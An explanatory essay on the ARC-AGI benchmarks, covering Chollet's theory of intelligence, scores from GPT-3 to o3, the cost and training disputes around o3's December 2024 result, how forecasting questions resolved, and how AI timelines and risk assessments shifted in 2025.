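# ARC-AGI scores as evidence about AI timelines and risk

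## What the ARC tests measure and what was expected before December 2024

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that measure how well a person or computer system handles unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first one in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series and awards prizes for high scores. ARC-AGI-1, the original, consists of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but made the puzzles harder, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced them with interactive games with no stated rules or goal.

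ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Between 2020 and 2024, large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, improved quickly on exams and coding problems but barely improved on ARC puzzles that children can solve. Chollet took this contrast as a sign that the models lacked something essential to AGI, and it brought ARC scores into arguments about when AGI might arrive. Many people who expected AGI soon thought that models would come to do well on ARC-AGI-1, as they had on other tests.

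### The format of a task

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which an input grid turns into an output grid. It then gives one more input without its output. A cell has one of ten colours, which software usually receives as digits. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the missing grid from scratch, including its height and width. Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones:

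```
Pair 1              Pair 2              Test
0 0 0    0 3 0      5 0 0    5 5 5      0 0 0    ? ? ?
0 3 0 -> 3 3 3      0 0 0 -> 5 0 0      0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0      0 0 0    5 0 0      0 7 0    ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits at least two rules: colour the four neighbours of the marked cell, or extend its colour along the whole row and column. The second pair rules out the neighbours rule, because the 5s reach the far edges. It also shows that the colour need not be 3. Extending the 7 along its row and column in the test grid gives 0 7 0 in the first two lines and 7 7 7 in the last. An answer with even one wrong cell gets no credit. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) allowed three attempts per test grid, and the later competitions allow two. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with rules such as continuing a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle.

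The figures below depend a good deal on which puzzles a system attempted. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe 400 easy public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks, and two unpublished sets of 100 tasks each, one semi-private and one private. They test commercial models on the semi-private set, and the companies that make those models could in principle record the tasks as they pass through their servers. The private set stays on competition machines with no internet access. Chollet and colleagues suspect that the sets differ in difficulty, which makes comparisons between them risky.

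### Chollet's theory of intelligence

Chollet built the puzzles to fit a theory. In 2019 he argued that AI researchers had mostly measured skill, such as how well a program plays chess or classifies images. Among humans, skill is decent evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can put knowledge into it directly or give it unlimited practice. Skill that they "buy" this way, in Chollet's word, is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

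He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems reach the same skill over the same range of tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice. The definition also gives weight to "generalization difficulty", roughly how far a new task departs from what the system already knows, so a system gets no credit for repeating its training material.

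On this view, a high score on an exam-style test is ambiguous. Language models are trained on a large share of the internet, including worked exam questions, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or adapted a stored one. ARC-AGI-1 is meant to remove this ambiguity. Each task is supposed to have its own logic, and neither the system nor its developers see the test tasks in advance. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is "Core Knowledge", such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, which children have by about age four. If the design works, the score reflects fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply learned skills.

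Chollet acknowledged that ARC might not work, and nobody had checked whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. He thought that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative" and compared it with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to other cognitive abilities. Later critics questioned his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the benchmark measures only aptitude at one class of abstraction puzzle, and *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a solver that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems.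 The missing validation is the most serious of these gaps for forecasting, because a forecast needs some link between puzzle scores and other abilities, and in 2024 the case for that link was still theoretical.

### Scores from 2020 to 2024

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored 0%, and its successor GPT-4o (2024) scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares these scores with the "up to 50%" that much cruder methods could have reached years earlier.

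The crude method was brute-force program search. A programmer writes a library of elementary grid operations, and the computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces every demonstration pair. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% on the private set, in a field of 913 teams. Chollet and colleagues explain that the figure of about 50% counts every private task that at least one team solved in 2020, which came to 49%. No single entry came near that, and the best brute-force entry in any year reached 40%. The comparison with GPT-4o is therefore between one model, given a plain prompt, and the combined successes of all the entrants, although GPT-4o also did badly compared with the 20% winner alone.

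In these results, systems with vast stores of knowledge scored lower than blind search, as one would expect if they lacked something other than knowledge. But if blind search can solve half the test, that half is poor evidence of intelligence, and Chollet and colleagues conceded that it gives no useful signal about AGI. They still took the slow rise of the top score, from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the start of 2024, as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled. That assumes the test tracks AGI, which was the point in dispute.

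### The debate of June 2024

On June 11, 2024, Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. The main award was for a score of 85%. They announced it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel had recently interviewed several researchers who were optimistic about language models, and he spent most of the conversation arguing their side.

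Chollet's central claim was that a language model stores a huge number of small programs, meaning learned patterns for solving kinds of problem. Given a prompt, it retrieves one and applies it, but it cannot put together a new one when none fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. He said models could manage shifts of three or five because those are common online, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. Making models bigger adds more stored programs, which makes them more skilful and useful but, by his definition, no more intelligent.

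He therefore complained to Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", partly because it led the large laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and partly because the excitement over language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for every other approach. He gave no calculation for the figure. It also depends largely on his view that language models are an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. If they turn out to lead to AGI, the money and talent that went into them brought it closer.

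Patel replied that people drill too, and that nobody accuses a child who has practised algebra for years of having memorised it. He also cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. That answer is hard to refute, which is a weakness, because one can describe almost any success as retrieval if nobody can inspect the stored templates. Patel then asked whether the distinction would matter if models did all remote work. Chollet conceded that memorisation could automate almost anything in an unchanging world, but said that real jobs are full of novelty. He predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

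A narrower disagreement, over how hard it would be to add slow, deliberate reasoning to models, bears most directly on timelines. Patel's optimistic friends agreed that models lacked such reasoning, but expected to add it within a couple of years by rewarding models for chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Chollet called that an empirical question, but his intuition was that adding such reasoning was the hard part and had no obvious solution.

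Chollet also said in advance what would change his mind. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year, and if one did, he would want to know how. He would not count a score from a model trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles, because it would be relying on overlap with the test, but he considered it legitimate to let a model write and run code. When Patel asked whether 80% would mean that AGI was on track, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided the training had not tried to anticipate the test. He thought solving ARC on those terms would be a huge milestone but probably not AGI in itself. To change his mind about language models generally, he wanted "a critical mass of cases" in which they adapted on the fly to tasks new to them. These commitments were unusually specific for such a debate, but the main condition concerns training data, which AI companies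 mostly keep to themselves, so a high score from a commercial model was always going to leave room for argument.

### Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o

The first challenge came the same month from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, who spent six days on the puzzles. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), he reported a score of 50% on a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text versions, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and it wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle. His software ran them on the demonstration pairs, picked the 12 most promising programs that failed, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. He submitted three answers per puzzle, chosen by a vote among the programs that got every demonstration right.

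With only 100 tasks, the standard error was 5 percentage points. The title's claim to be the state of the art ("SoTA") was also wrong for the public tasks, because an earlier system had scored about as well on them. Greenblatt acknowledged that he would not have made the claim if he had known. GPT-4o might also have seen the public puzzles during training, but a later official run largely removes this doubt. Memorised answers should have produced a higher score on the public set than on the semi-private one, but Chollet and colleagues list his method at 42% and 43% respectively.

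Greenblatt argued against the claim that language models learn nothing while they answer. He reasoned that scoring 50% takes at least a little learning on each puzzle. Choosing among a few thousand programs could not account for all of it, because a few thousand random Python programs would not include a correct one. He concluded that GPT-4o must learn something from the examples in its prompt, though much less competently than a person would. He expected ARC-AGI to be one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale". Knoop had opposed SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for very expensive AI models, arguing that language models would not scale to AGI. Greenblatt wrote that if this was wrong, people would badly underestimate the danger. But he did not think ARC-AGI was a good measure of that danger, since a few days of clever prompting could raise the score without improving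 anything more important.

Chollet saw Greenblatt's method as an example of the approach he had recommended for years. In remarks that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, he replied that writing many programs, running them and keeping those that pass is program synthesis, with the language model supplying the intuition about where to search. One commenter objected that if any model with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid, the claim that AGI needs hybrids has little content. Another answered that a language model would refute the claim if it could score highly by simply taking the puzzles as prompts and returning answers. GPT-4o was far from being able to do this.

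### Test-time training and the eve of o3

The other advance of 2024 was to change the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed once training ends, through brief extra training on each puzzle. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, reported 53.0% on the public evaluation tasks in November, using a fairly small model of eight billion parameters. For each puzzle, they hid one demonstration pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They also transformed the grids, for instance by swapping rows and columns, to get more practice material. The resulting parameter changes applied to that puzzle only. The model then solved several transformed versions of the test grid, and a vote selected the final answers.

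The technique raised the score of the group's own base model from 18.3% to 47.1%; the 53.0% came from applying it to another team's stronger model. Adding program synthesis raised the score to 61.9%, close to the 60.2% that Akyürek and colleagues give for the average human on these tasks. Chollet had quoted Patel a much higher human figure, 85%, which according to Greenblatt came from the easier training tasks. The combined system, which ARC Prize describes as a joint entry from MIT and Cornell, scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. In the prize competition, which used the private set, a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5% using the same technique. MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not share its code.

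Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI had pioneered the method in 2023, and *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) attributes a threefold gain on the private set to it. Chollet had praised it on the podcast as what language models lacked. He and his colleagues took the new scores as confirmation that frozen models cannot handle novelty. They wrote that no system that predicted grids without such adaptation scored above 11%, though their own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% with a plain prompt. An optimist could agree that models need this adaptation and still argue that it is easy to add, since a brief extra training step had more than doubled a small model's score. That looks more like the straightforward add-on Patel's friends had in mind than like a new architecture of intelligence.

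OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, tested their expectation more directly. It was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it scored 18% on the semi-private set. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the ARC Prize organisers judged that such models had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that AGI still needed new ideas.

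In a report on the state of the benchmark as of December 5, 2024, Chollet and colleagues still called ARC-AGI the most important unsolved benchmark in AI, undefeated "by a considerable margin", and took the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that no solution existed yet. The unclaimed prize was weaker evidence than they suggested, because entrants had to solve 100 tasks in 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Their failure showed little about what a large company could do with a private model and a large budget. In the same report, Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% by generating about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars, and concluded that a score means little unless one knows how much computing power was used to achieve it.

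The optimists' published odds were fairly moderate. Greenblatt had given an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially improve the score, but only a 35% chance that three top engineers could get GPT-4o to score 85% with a year's work and $10 million of computing, at under $100 per puzzle. Knoop had told Patel that he expected the puzzles to take years to solve.

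## The o3 score of December 2024, its cost and the forecasts it settled

A score that Knoop had expected to take years came within six months. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in a livestream, where ARC Prize presented the model's results. ARC Prize had tested an early version, o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing power. On 400 public tasks it scored 82.8% and 91.5% respectively. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% on the semi-private set in September.

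OpenAI told the organisers that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier puzzles. It did not explain how the model turned as many as 1,024 attempts into the answers it submitted.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet published his interpretation on the ARC Prize website the same day. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to unfamiliar tasks and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He had said in June that he would not count a score that came from training on millions of ARC-like puzzles, but he did not consider OpenAI's training on 300 puzzles a reason to dismiss this score.

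He also wrote that o3 was not AGI. Even in the expensive run, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. Early trials suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation, while a smart person could score over 95% without practice. In his view, AGI will have arrived once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, a standard that no score on a single benchmark can meet.

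Chollet viewed a language model as a store of small programs and suggested that o3 could combine them into new ones. It would write many chains of reasoning, each a set of plain-language instructions for solving the puzzle, and search among them for one that works, while a second model judged which looked promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games by exploring branching sequences of moves. He marked this mechanism as speculation but was less careful when he wrote that o3's gains over the GPT series prove that "architecture is everything". That claim has little support if his guess about the mechanism is wrong.

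A simpler guess came from *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter passed on a rumour that the model wrote 1,024 separate chains of reasoning and submitted the most common answer. ARC Prize's counts of tokens (words or pieces of words) fit this. The cheap run used 33.5 million tokens for 600 attempts and the expensive run used 5.7 billion for 102,400, about 56,000 tokens per attempt in each case. The extra computing power therefore went into more attempts of about the same length.

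The discussion also quotes a remark from the launch that o3 was "powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". RL, or reinforcement learning, is the reward-based training that Patel's optimistic friends had expected to add reasoning to models. If more RL made o3 better, they were largely right in their disagreement with Chollet over how hard adding reasoning would be.

### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another model. The expensive run used 57 million tokens per task and the cheap run 335,000. ARC Prize has changed the price twice, with these results for the semi-private tasks:

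| Price applied in | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 attempts | Per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The March price was that of o1-pro, a very expensive OpenAI model. Knoop considered it a closer match for the computing power o3 had used, Dataconomy reported. The new price led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. The latest price is that of o3-pro. The model's work was the same throughout. These are all retail prices, so they do not show what OpenAI spent. The figures for the public tasks are less reliable, because ARC Prize's current table still lists the cheap run at the March price, $66,772. ARC Prize originally gave $6,677 for that run.

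Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued that the cost made the result much less impressive. He calculated that the expensive run generated about 43 million words per task, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to solve puzzles that took his ten-year-old about four minutes. He granted that this was "something", but said it was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

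This objection applies mostly to the expensive run. In the cheap run, o3 solved three quarters of the puzzles, though it still wrote a great deal, about 250,000 words per task. The expensive run used 172 times the computing power and roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the latest price, each of the dozen or so additional puzzles cost about $38,000.

Ord had made a more careful argument in January, in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). ARC Prize's chart showed cost on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the cost by the same factor, so readers could easily overlook that o3's expensive run used over 1,000 times as much computing power as the cheapest version of o1. Nobody had published scores for the two models at the same cost, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from spending more.

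He then estimated how long the cost gap would take to close. The expensive run cost about $3,000 per task at the original price, and an untrained person would do the same task for $3. He reckoned, from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap takes about five years to close. In his view, the jump from o1 to o3 therefore showed what would become affordable around 2030, rather than three months of progress.

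Many people replied that the price would soon come down. In April, Ord pointed out that the estimate had instead risen tenfold, and that at the new price o3 was barely above the trend set by o1. His point became much weaker when ARC Prize later lowered its estimate. Costs also fell much faster than he had assumed. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 for $0.49 per task, about a fiftieth of the latest estimate for o3-preview's cheap run and less than a person would charge. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% for a presumed $44 per task, about a hundredth of $4,560. At the rate of decline Ord had assumed, either reduction would have taken around three years.

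Some of the saving may come from models' familiarity with ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a task. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours, so the model had probably learned the pairings from ARC data in its training.

### Training on ARC puzzles

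OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3-preview on ARC-AGI puzzles. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a LessWrong post, objects that this makes comparisons with models not trained on them misleading. The post adds that humans had to decide to train o3 on such puzzles. It argues that if general intelligence requires countless skills about as hard to learn as solving these puzzles, a system that needs its developers to prepare it for each one does not have general intelligence. One reply said that machine learning usually progresses this way, with different data and an adjusted algorithm leading to a better score.

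ARC Prize publishes the training set so that systems can learn the format and the basic concepts. OpenAI staff said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they had done no further ARC-specific training on the final model. Three hundred puzzles could have taught the model what kinds of rules to expect, though they could not have supplied the answers to the test. Chollet and Knoop later accepted a version of this worry, writing in their 2026 report that reasoning models can now "overfit" to a private test without memorising any of it, if its tasks closely resemble the public ones. They could not say how much this raises scores.

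A test of o3-preview without the ARC data would have helped answer that, but Ord noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had released no such result. The nearest substitute is the o3 released that month, which OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the result because the tasks it finished first tended to be easier.

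Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, saw this as a failed replication. In April he wrote in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that the best stable score from the released models was far below the advertised 75% and arguably worse than the 61% a team at MIT had reached in November. He had complained in December that viewers of the livestream might think o3 had taken the test without preparation, as a person would. Some readers answered that a system that developers can tune to human level on intellectual puzzles is still an important advance.

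He hedged that comparison with "if the measures are the same", but the MIT team's figure was for the public tasks. On the semi-private ones, its system scored 47.5%, below the released o3. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 tested in April was a different model from December's, adapted for chat and running with less computing power, so the April test was not a replication in the usual sense. With so many changes at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% cannot show how much the ARC training had contributed. Marcus was right, though, that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the December score. The April results do show that a model without direct ARC training could score about three times as high as o1-preview, although ARC Prize thought it had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles indirectly.

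### Whether o3 found the intended rules

A solver can draw the correct grid using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around concepts such as inside and outside, and asked them to state their rule along with each answer. The released o3, given the grids as digits, solved about 76% of the puzzles, and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong, or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

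In one puzzle the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the digits that appeared least often, sorted them by size and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so the rule could fail if someone recoloured the grid.

The comparison with people is rough because about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures, so nobody knows whether they would take similar shortcuts with digits. Beger and colleagues did not test o3-preview. Even if the 27% applied to it, it would have used the intended rules for about 55 of the 76 puzzles it solved in the cheap run, about three times as many as o1-preview solved by any rule. The shortcuts are a good reason to doubt that o3 reasons as people do, but a weaker reason to doubt that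 it was a large advance.

Scores can also understate what a model has worked out. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 images instead of digits, it drew only 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. A post by the blogger anokas just after the o3 announcement, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, had argued that a similar problem held back earlier models. They did well on small puzzles but struggled once the example grids contained more than about 512 cells in total, whereas people's success hardly depends on size. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 cells, and o3 could cope with perhaps 4,000.

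To test whether puzzle size limits models' scores, anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column, which leaves the logic about the same. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. If this explanation is right, earlier models reasoned better than their scores suggested, and part of o3's jump came from passing a size threshold close to the size of most ARC puzzles. The jump would then be a poor guide to how suddenly reasoning had improved.

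### How the forecasting questions came out

Four forecasting questions used the 85% threshold of the ARC Prize grand prize. o3-preview had passed 85%, but its score counted for only one of them.

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, opened the question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) in July 2024, and four forecasters answered it. Their median was July 8, 2026, and the middle half of their forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on December 20, 2024, six months before that range began. Only the expensive runs had scored above 85%, so cost cannot have mattered to the resolution. The score on the semi-private set was 87.5% on 100 tasks, which is 2.5 points above the threshold, with a standard error of about 3 points. Four people are too few to show what forecasters in general believed, though they erred in the same direction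 as Knoop and Chollet.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* opened in October 2024 and was almost the same question. It had 19 forecasters and was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 18, 2026. The titles do not explain why this one was still open. Either its resolution criteria excluded o3, for instance by requiring the private set or limiting cost, or nobody had yet applied them.

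Greenblatt's question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had about 65 traders on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money. It allowed commercial models but set a cost limit of roughly $10,000, and Greenblatt warned that he did not know how to apply the limit to a model without a public price. At December 2024 prices, o3's cheap run on the public tasks cost $6,677 and scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short of 85%. The expensive run scored 91.5% but cost about $570,000 at the same price per token. The market resolved NO for 2024. One trader who had bet on YES admitted to not reading the detailed rules first. At the March 2025 price, even the cheap run would have exceeded the limit, so the outcome would have been the same.

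The largest of these markets, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, had about 200 traders and stood at 49% on December 16, four days before the announcement. Winning the prize required 85% on the private set, and the rules barred closed models, so o3 could not have won at any score. ARC Prize, the organiser, reported that it awarded no grand prize in 2024. It moved the 2025 contest to ARC-AGI-2, while the market kept to the original puzzles, so entrants had little reason to keep working on them. The market later fell to 12% and stood at 7% in February 2026, after the deadline. AI systems became much better and cheaper at these puzzles over the same period, but the market depended on who could enter the contest and what they could win.

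## How timelines and risk assessments were revised in 2025

Besides settling forecasting questions, o3 led some people to expect AGI sooner. It is hard to tell how much its ARC score contributed, except where people gave their reasons, because OpenAI announced several other results on the same day. o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. It scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, up from 48.9% for o1. Its estimated rating in programming contests would have placed it about 175th among human competitors.

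### Changes in AGI timelines

The clearest example came from an online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement tries to find ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. One commenter called the ARC result "a huge update for me". The commenter had found Chollet's case against language models fairly convincing, mainly because he had a test that no model had beaten, and had half expected him to dismiss o3's score as contrary to the spirit of the test. Chollet instead called it a breakthrough.

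One commenter had previously given a fairly significant probability to AGI being impossible this century. They now found it much less plausible that AGI was 100 years away, but still thought it was many years off. Another participant, whose timelines stayed in the 2030s, called o3 a concrete step towards AGI but saw unsolved problems with planning, long projects and permanent memory. A third lost much of their excitement after learning how much text o3 had written per puzzle.

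The more someone's view had relied on ARC, the more the score should have changed it. Patel's optimistic friends already expected models to learn to reason, so they had little to revise. Someone who doubted short timelines because models failed at ARC had lost their main evidence.

On LessWrong, a sceptic in the *o3* discussion asked why o3's result was a bigger deal than the last several times a model had beaten a supposedly hard benchmark. They suspected that o3 had used brute force, which works only when answers are easy to check. One reply argued that human labour keeps its long-term value only if AI research hits a wall somewhere. It made the modest claim, which the evidence supports, that o3 had ruled out "a small but nonzero number of locations" for that wall.

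Few people quantified how much they revised their forecasts. One writer on AI safety concluded that AGI might be a year closer, noting that public forecasts had moved by about that much, which was within their usual fluctuations. Forecasts for mathematics were better documented. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, had predicted a score of 25% on that benchmark by the end of 2025, and o3 reached it a year early.

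Besiroglu's comment appears in *o3 oh my*, a long survey of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz wrote that the ARC score was not "a direct harbinger of AGI". He cared more about programming, where he thought it plausible that o3 had reached the level of AGI, and he expected AGI in general to follow soon after. A reader objected that a system scoring 71.7% on SWE-bench had not yet reached that level in programming. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also thought people were giving ARC too much weight, and was most excited about FrontierMath.

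Others were impressed by the speed of progress. Jason Wei of OpenAI pointed out that only three months had passed between o1 and o3. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing and o3 before it. He added that much of the improvement came from spending over $1,000 on a task, a step that a company cannot repeat many times. The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected faster progress in 2025 because companies could now combine larger models with more inference compute, a reason that does not depend on any one benchmark.

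ARC scores helped answer the claim that AI progress had stopped. *What happened with AI in 2024?*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, listed the ARC score first among three o3 results that undermined this claim. The group later added a note that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath without at first acknowledging it, which raised doubts about that benchmark's credibility. The conclusion did not depend on FrontierMath, since the ARC and programming scores had also risen sharply. It is much harder to show how much more progress is needed to reach AGI.

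### Bengio's note in the International AI Safety Report

The score's most prominent appearance in safety policy was in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks by 96 experts. The experts finished writing on December 5, 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement, so their chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note to update the report. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an important test of abstract reasoning, one that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He did not name the test in that sentence, but the chart beside it labels ARC-AGI as the measure of abstract reasoning.

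Bengio's update is one of the few by a prominent researcher that concerned ARC specifically. Its size is unclear because he did not say when he had expected a model to pass.

He took o3's results together as evidence that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up, and thought that more inference compute might overcome some earlier limits. He linked o3's gains in science and programming to the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, because earlier advances in those fields had produced more evidence of such risks. But he wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects, and no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks. He therefore used the ARC result to support his point about the pace of progress, but not to argue for any particular danger.

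Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left ARC out of the corresponding chart in the second edition and used two mathematics tests, a science test and SWE-bench Verified instead. To project capabilities to 2030, they relied on the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. They reported that this length had reached about 30 minutes and was doubling roughly every seven months. They also warned that benchmarks often fail to predict performance in practice. They kept the point that a model's abilities can improve after its development when people let it use more computing power at inference.

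### What the score implied about danger

The best argument that the score mattered for safety is that extra attempts had roughly halved o3-preview's errors, so someone with more money could get better results from the same model. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord examined what this might mean for regulation.

Some rules on AI apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations, and a US executive order used 10^26. The aim is to regulate the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for comparing training with inference, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

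```
effective orders of magnitude =
    orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference
```

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 calculations, which is below both thresholds, and runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 calculations, which is above both. A regulator could also count inference compute, but would then have to regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

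The calculation assumes that performance keeps improving over such a wide range. Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop helping much earlier, and cited ARC Prize's chart as an example of a 10,000-fold increase without a plateau. But the factor of 10,000 compares o3 with o1-mini, a smaller and older model, so the chart is weaker evidence than it appears. Within o3-preview, the increase was 172-fold. OpenAI had already shown in September 2024 that o1 did better on a mathematics contest with more inference compute. The ARC result added evidence from a different kind of problem, measured by an outside organisation.

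Expensive inference could also make AI safer in some ways. Ord reasoned that if each copy of a model needs 100 times as much computing power, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the day it is ready. Anyone who steals a model or downloads a freely available one still has to pay to run it. The first systems that match human workers might even cost more than those workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. The safety writer who thought AGI might be a year closer made similar points, and added that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model. The writer also hoped that models reasoning in plain language would be easier to supervise, but later decided that the additional reinforcement learning was bad for safety.

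These benefits last only while inference is expensive, and the cost of matching o3-preview's cheap run fell sharply within a year. Companies can also use the extra computing power during training, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero. The program played against itself, using a slow search through possible moves to improve on its first guesses. DeepMind then trained it to predict the results of that search, which improved its first guesses, and repeated the process many times. Ord thought a similar loop might let AI systems improve very rapidly. If it works for reasoning in general, a new model could do cheaply what its predecessor did at high cost.

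ARC's grid puzzles do not test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a pathogen, working alone for days or deceiving operators. The LessWrong sceptic asked for any sign that o3's progress on well-defined problems would carry over to acting independently in the real world. Another commenter replied that o3 was like a person with severe damage to the parts of the brain responsible for agency and memory. This commenter thought engineers could add both fairly easily, so it would be "a bad gamble" to assume the gaps would last.

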